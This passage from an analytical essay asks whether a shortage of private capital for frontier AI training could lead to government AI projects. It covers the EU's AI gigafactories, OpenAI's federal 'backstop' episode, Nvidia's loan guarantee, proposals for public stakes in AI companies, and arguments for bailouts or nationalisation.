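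Railways also needed the state's help. Parliament had to authorise British lines and gave companies the power to buy land from unwilling owners. The US government gave some railroads land and lent them money. Private companies still built and ran most of the lines in both countries. The British government took control of the railways in 1914 and the American government in 1917, both for security reasons during the First World War, long after private investors had paid for the tracks.

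### Europe's AI gigafactories

If a shortage of private capital leads to government AI projects, Europe is a natural place to look for them, because it has no cloud company as large as Amazon or Microsoft. The European Union plans to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI models.

Companies will pay for most of this. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can cover up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Participating countries must at least match this, and a consortium pays the rest, including the running costs. The EU has chosen to buy computing time, according to *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body that manages the EU's supercomputers. Payments start when a site opens and continue for five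 years, so the consortium has to finance construction itself.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum extra EU money per site for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU money adds up to €5 billion, or €10 billion with the minimum contribution from participating countries. That is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission also expects at least €20 billion of private investment. But the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's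 *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

The 17% limit could reduce the public contribution further. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion from the EU, but EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

The consortium will also run the site. An organisation under European control must lead the consortium, and a public body must approve major changes of ownership or purpose and access for foreign users who might threaten the EU's interests. Otherwise the law leaves management to the consortium. EuroHPC JU describes the public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer". They can't decide when other customers start or stop training, and they don't receive a copy of those customers' models. The gigafactories therefore receive state funding but aren't government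 AGI projects.

The EU could come closer to a government project by using its own computing time. The law allows it to give free time to developers of open frontier models, which it would choose through a competition. Suppose the EU and participating countries each bought 17% of a 100,000-chip site and could use their 34,000 chips together for 100 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, the run would be:

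34,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about six times the size of GPT-4's training run, but less than a quarter of Grok 4's. All seven sites together, at their minimum full size, would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, 40% of what Colossus 2 has now.

When private capital was scarce, European governments offered to become customers and left companies in charge. This fits the view that a shortage of private money leads to guarantees rather than government projects. But it is fairly weak evidence about a trillion-dollar cluster, because a consortium can still finance most of a €5 billion site. A government asked to pay for nearly all of a much larger site would have more reason to demand control.

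The gigafactories may also need American customers. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites viable will probably include the American technology companies the EU wants to depend on less. The tender lets hyperscalers be major customers and run their own services on the capacity they buy.

It isn't yet clear how many companies want to build on these terms. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The original deadline was still three weeks away, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that in November, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies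 teamed up to bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region.

Some governments also needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money, so EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the medium sites a new deadline of February 2027.

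## What happens when investors will not pay

A developer that can't raise the money for its next cluster has several options short of a government project. The table lists them in order of increasing state involvement.

| Outcome | Who bears the loss if the cluster fails | Who decides on training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or later run | Existing shareholders and lenders | The developer |
| Merger into a richer company | The developer's shareholders at first, then the buyer's | The buyer |
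| Tax relief | Taxpayers for the part they subsidise, investors for the rest | The developer |
| Loan guarantee | Shareholders first, then the guarantor | The developer, within any conditions of the guarantee |
| Public shareholding | All shareholders, including the public | The developer, if the public's shares carry few votes |
| Rescue | Mostly taxpayers | The developer or its creditors, on terms the state sets |
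| Nationalisation | The former owners if the state seizes the company, taxpayers if it pays for it | The state |

Only nationalisation would normally lead to a government project as Anderson-Samways and Delaney define it. The other kinds of state help can cost a lot without giving the state control of training.

### A smaller run or a richer owner

The simplest response is to spend less. Friar said in November 2025 that OpenAI might do so by "pulling back on investment" if it had to break even, according to Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the company (Warren (2026)).

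The delay might be short. Suppose investors will pay for only half the computing power a developer wants. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the same budget will buy the full amount in about 2.6 years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as Aschenbrenner expected, the developer could reach the abilities it originally wanted in about six months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in a downturn, because developers would have fewer chips for experiments, so the delay would likely be between six months and 2.6 years. A government that paid for the other half of the cluster would avoid that delay.

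"Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025), describes a retreat by investors. Developers run out of good training data, and a trade war and fears of recession make investors cautious. Companies finish the data centres they have already funded but can't finance larger training runs. In early 2027 the leading developer, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one last run with five times the computation of any earlier public model.

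The scenario has two endings. In one, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and many start-ups fold or turn to consulting. The biggest companies survive, and investors cautiously return during 2028. In the other, the training run succeeds, rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and a competitor matches the model four months later.

The government doesn't take over AI development in either of the scenario's endings. By then, policymakers have decided AI won't give anyone a decisive military advantage, so they have little reason to pay for a larger training run. But the scenario assumes AI hits technical limits, and neither the plateau nor the funding shortage had arrived by December 2026. It is little help in predicting what a government would do if the money ran out while models were still improving quickly.

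A developer that couldn't continue alone might also sell itself. Microsoft would be an obvious buyer for OpenAI, since it already owns about 27% of the company and has rights to its models, according to Warren. Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Any of the three could support a developer with income from its other businesses, as long as its own shareholders still believed in AI. Competition authorities might block the sale, which would leave the developer with fewer ways to survive without public money.

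### The "backstop" episode

At a Wall Street Journal technology conference on 5 November 2025, Friar suggested a federal guarantee. She said a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more for each dollar of its own money. When the Journal asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly". She also called AI "almost a national strategic asset".

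She withdrew the suggestion that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that government and industry had to expand the country's industrial capacity together. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* gives both statements. The first seems unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue, because she had described how a guarantee would change the terms of a loan.

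The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that lose in the market. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that the federal government would not bail out the industry. As Warren pointed out, Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but hadn't rejected federal help for AI companies in general.

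OpenAI had asked for federal help twice that year. In March, it recommended tax credits, loans and other government support for companies building AI infrastructure, according to Warren. On 27 October, it wrote to the White House again. In the letter, signed by its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, it asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres (Lehane 2025).

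The October letter does mention loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of goods such as transformers, cables and raw materials. Critics sometimes blur this distinction. Warren's 18 November letter to Sacks, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), describes OpenAI as asking for guarantees that could prop up its data centres. Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, but less so with the March request for loans or with what Friar said on stage.

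OpenAI asked the US to extend the chips tax credit to AI data centers. The credit covers 35% of a project's cost, and Congress would have to approve the extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). In late January 2026, Warren was still asking OpenAI whether it stood by the request, and Sacks had not replied to her questions about a backstop.

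The tax credit could be worth much more to a developer than a guarantee. In the earlier example, a $100 billion cluster financed at 10% interest needs $63 billion in revenue a year. A guarantee that halved the interest rate would cut that to $56 billion, while a tax credit for 35% of the cluster's price would cut it to about $41 billion. A guarantee matters more when lenders would otherwise refuse to lend at any reasonable rate.

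The credit would also cost taxpayers more. If half of the $800 billion of capital spending that Moody's expects from six companies in 2026 qualified, the credit would cost $140 billion a year. That is more than the government would spend today if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and the government would still have no control over training.

### A guarantee from Nvidia

In August 2026, OpenAI turned instead to its chip supplier, Nvidia, which announced that it would guarantee $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, later said the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way (Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026)).

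Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in its third quarter, and at that rate about five months' profit would cover the whole guarantee. But it would probably have to pay just when demand for AI, and therefore for its chips, had collapsed. A government's income comes from a much wider range of sources, which gives lenders a good reason to prefer a federal guarantee.

Nvidia wanted sales in return for taking the risk. A government might want safety tests or military access, and those conditions could come closer to control. Still, a private company has already done what Friar proposed the state do, and the sum involved is larger than the expected cost of either Colossus 2 or Fairwater Wisconsin.

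### What the US government has paid for

The US government has put money into companies that supply the AI industry. In 2025 it took a 10% stake in Intel and announced an investment of about $10 billion in the company's factories. Eight months later the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and President Trump said he should have asked for more (Malay Mail, 2026). The government has invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office, including several in critical minerals, according to the Miami Herald.

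As of 1 October 2026, the US government had no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The federal loan closest to AI development is probably the $1 billion for restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts the loan as support for the industry, along with tax relief and export promotion. The loan pays for electricity generation and gives the government no say over what Microsoft trains.

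Other critics say that a less visible bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a company cash or credit guarantees, while a covert one helps it through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors.

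Their main example is a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. It would enact many of the industry's preferred energy policies, but contains no explicit promise to rescue AI companies. They also cite an August decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to exempt certain data centre debt from key requirements.

"Bailout" is misleading for at least part of this, because faster permits help a company that can't build quickly enough for its customers but do little for one that has run out of customers. The exemption for debt is more relevant to the cost argument because it lets data centre owners sell their debt to more investors, so private money can pay for more clusters before it runs out. If those clusters then fail, more of the financial system will share the losses, which could make it harder for the government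 not to intervene.

### A public share in the companies

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Altman had been promoting a similar idea to the administration for a year, according to Axios (*Trump*, 2026). By July, he was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

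At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the government bought that many new shares, the money would pay for about ten months of OpenAI's computing at its 2026 rate. Giving the shares away wouldn't solve a shortage of finance, because OpenAI would receive no money for them. It might make the company more popular, or make the government less inclined to regulate it.

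Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, a one-time tax of 50% that the leading companies would pay in shares. If those shares carried ordinary votes, the government might be able to influence when the companies trained new models. But this plan wouldn't raise any money for training either. Investors who had lost half their holdings might also demand a higher return to pay for the next cluster.

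S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, makes the most careful case for small public stakes in AI companies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests that a separate public fund hold 1% to 5% of a company, with few or no votes. Citizens would share the profits, and companies that used public computing or other public support would give the public something in return. He insists on "no automatic rescue" and wants regulators to keep their full powers over the companies.

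Kalash writes that nationalisation "has already begun", because he counts equity stakes, subsidies and export controls as forms of it. His own proposal wouldn't be nationalisation under the definition used here, since the state would own a small part of the company and have no power over its models.

The promise of no rescue might be hard to keep. According to TechStory, the economist Jason Furman worries that any public stake implies that the government will step in if things go badly. A stake also gives the government a financial reason to want the company to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A public stake could therefore make a later rescue more likely without giving the government any control over training in the meantime.

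None of these plans had gone far by the autumn. According to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), no legal mechanism for a public stake existed in June. Anthropic and the White House said in July that they hadn't discussed one (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, PYMNTS, 2026). In late September Trump told TIME that he wouldn't nationalise the leading AI developers. When asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan, 2026).

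### A rescue after a crash

If AI companies collapsed and threatened the wider economy, the government could come under strong pressure to help, whatever officials had promised. New Consensus, an American think tank, expects policymakers to respond as they did to past banking crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government spent $250 billion rescuing major banks, and it stepped in again in 2023 when Silicon Valley Bank and two others failed.

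The rescue of 2008 cost about as much as the cheapest of the three clusters projected for the end of 2030. But a rescue on that scale needn't produce a larger model, because it would be meant to stop losses from spreading. The government could let a developer go bankrupt, protect only the banks and other lenders that had paid for data centres, and leave them to rent the computers to somebody else.

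Congress might also use a crash to restrain the industry. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University thinks a collapse in AI investment could resemble the 2008 financial crisis, and wants lawmakers to prepare reforms now. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* lists limits on circular investments and opaque debt among his proposals. Those limits would make it harder to finance the next cluster that way.

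Opponents of a rescue are already trying to rule it out. In November 2026, after the fall in AI shares, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to refuse public money for the industry under any circumstances. Such a promise is easy to make before a crash, but it would be much harder to keep if banks were failing.

### Nationalising what the market rejects

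Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (who is not connected to the senator's proposal) want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors stop funding them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argue that the companies may be valuable to the public even if they can never make a profit. Like CNAS, they point to short-lived leads and cheap competitors, but they argue that so many people use the products that losing them would do real harm.

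They would turn each company's research and product work into something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Public bodies would run the computers as a utility, as some cities run their water supply. Investors and executives would get no "golden parachute", and staff would move to civil service pay.

Schneier and Sanders make a real case for the state to fund what investors refuse to fund, and to control the training. But they oppose the government AGI project that the cost argument predicts. They call the goal of replacing people with AGI "fanciful and anti-social", and want to end the race to ever-larger training runs and limit the computing used for training according to its public costs and benefits. Under their plan, the next training run might well be smaller.

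To keep OpenAI's present plans, the government would have to cover the $278 billion shortfall that the company expects through 2030, which would add 29% to federal spending on research and development. Pay would also be an obstacle, because OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, according to figures that Warren cites. Many researchers would probably leave if any private developer could still afford them.

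Several readers of Schneier's site opposed spending public money on companies that had failed. One argued that somebody would buy what was left of them anyway. That seems likely for the researchers, the models and the better data centres, provided that richer companies still want them. They would then survive without nationalisation, so a government would have to nationalise them by choice, to keep them out of private hands.

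The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without waiting for the market to reject them. After readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners "should get nothing". He contrasts this with the French nationalisations of the 1980s, when the state paid industry huge sums. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies, though its dispute with Anthropic in February showed how uncertain the Act's reach is.

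If the government seized an AI company, its shareholders would bear the loss, but the government would still need money for another training run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so the government would also have to decide whether to honour, renegotiate or break their contracts with cloud companies. Private investors would be unlikely to offer new money after a seizure, so taxpayers would have to fund any further development.

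### Would a government pay for what investors refused?

The cost argument applies to a period of expansion, when most people expect a training run to be valuable but no company can afford it, so the state pays. A crash would more likely begin because investors had stopped believing AI would earn enough. The government would then face failing companies and unpaid debts, and a rescue could deal with both without anyone training a larger model.

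Investors' refusal to pay can also change the government's view of the run. In the earlier example, a $500 billion cluster was worth buying because it had a 50% chance of producing a model worth $2 trillion to the country. Suppose investors pull out because recent models have been disappointing, and officials conclude that the chance of success is only 20%. The expected benefit falls to $400 billion, so the government should refuse too. It should buy the cluster only if the chance of success is at least 25%.

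If investors refuse only because they can't collect enough of the benefits, the project's odds of success and its value to the country haven't changed, so the government should still pay. Schneier and Sanders describe a similar situation when they argue that the models are useful but have become commodities.

The case for a government project after a funding failure is therefore strongest if AI is still improving. Suppose cheap open-weight models have destroyed the developers' profits, but each new generation can still do important things that the last one couldn't. Intelligence agencies then report that China is about to start a much larger training run. American investors won't match it, because they expect rivals to copy the result. The president and Congress could reasonably decide to pay for their own run and keep the model.

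The government might be well placed to make that judgement. Under the voluntary framework of 2026, it can test some of the most capable models before release, so officials have evidence about AI besides share prices. They can also value military uses that a company couldn't sell to ordinary customers. And the government made a large paper profit on its investment in Intel, a struggling company, which may make officials more confident about buying what other investors don't want.

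Even then, the government would first have to decide that waiting, a merger or a guarantee was not good enough. A guarantee would be a poor remedy because the developer would expect to lose money even if the run succeeded. A contract would work better because the government could pay for the run, decide when it started and receive the finished model. That would be a government project, with cost and the fear of China among its causes.

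A crash could also make such a project much cheaper. At normal prices, a 100-day run on a $100 billion cluster costs about $8.4 billion, or 4% of the federal research budget. If data centres stood idle for lack of customers, their owners might accept far less. The government could then rent a cluster instead of building one. But richer AI companies could rent it too, and price would no longer be the obstacle for them.
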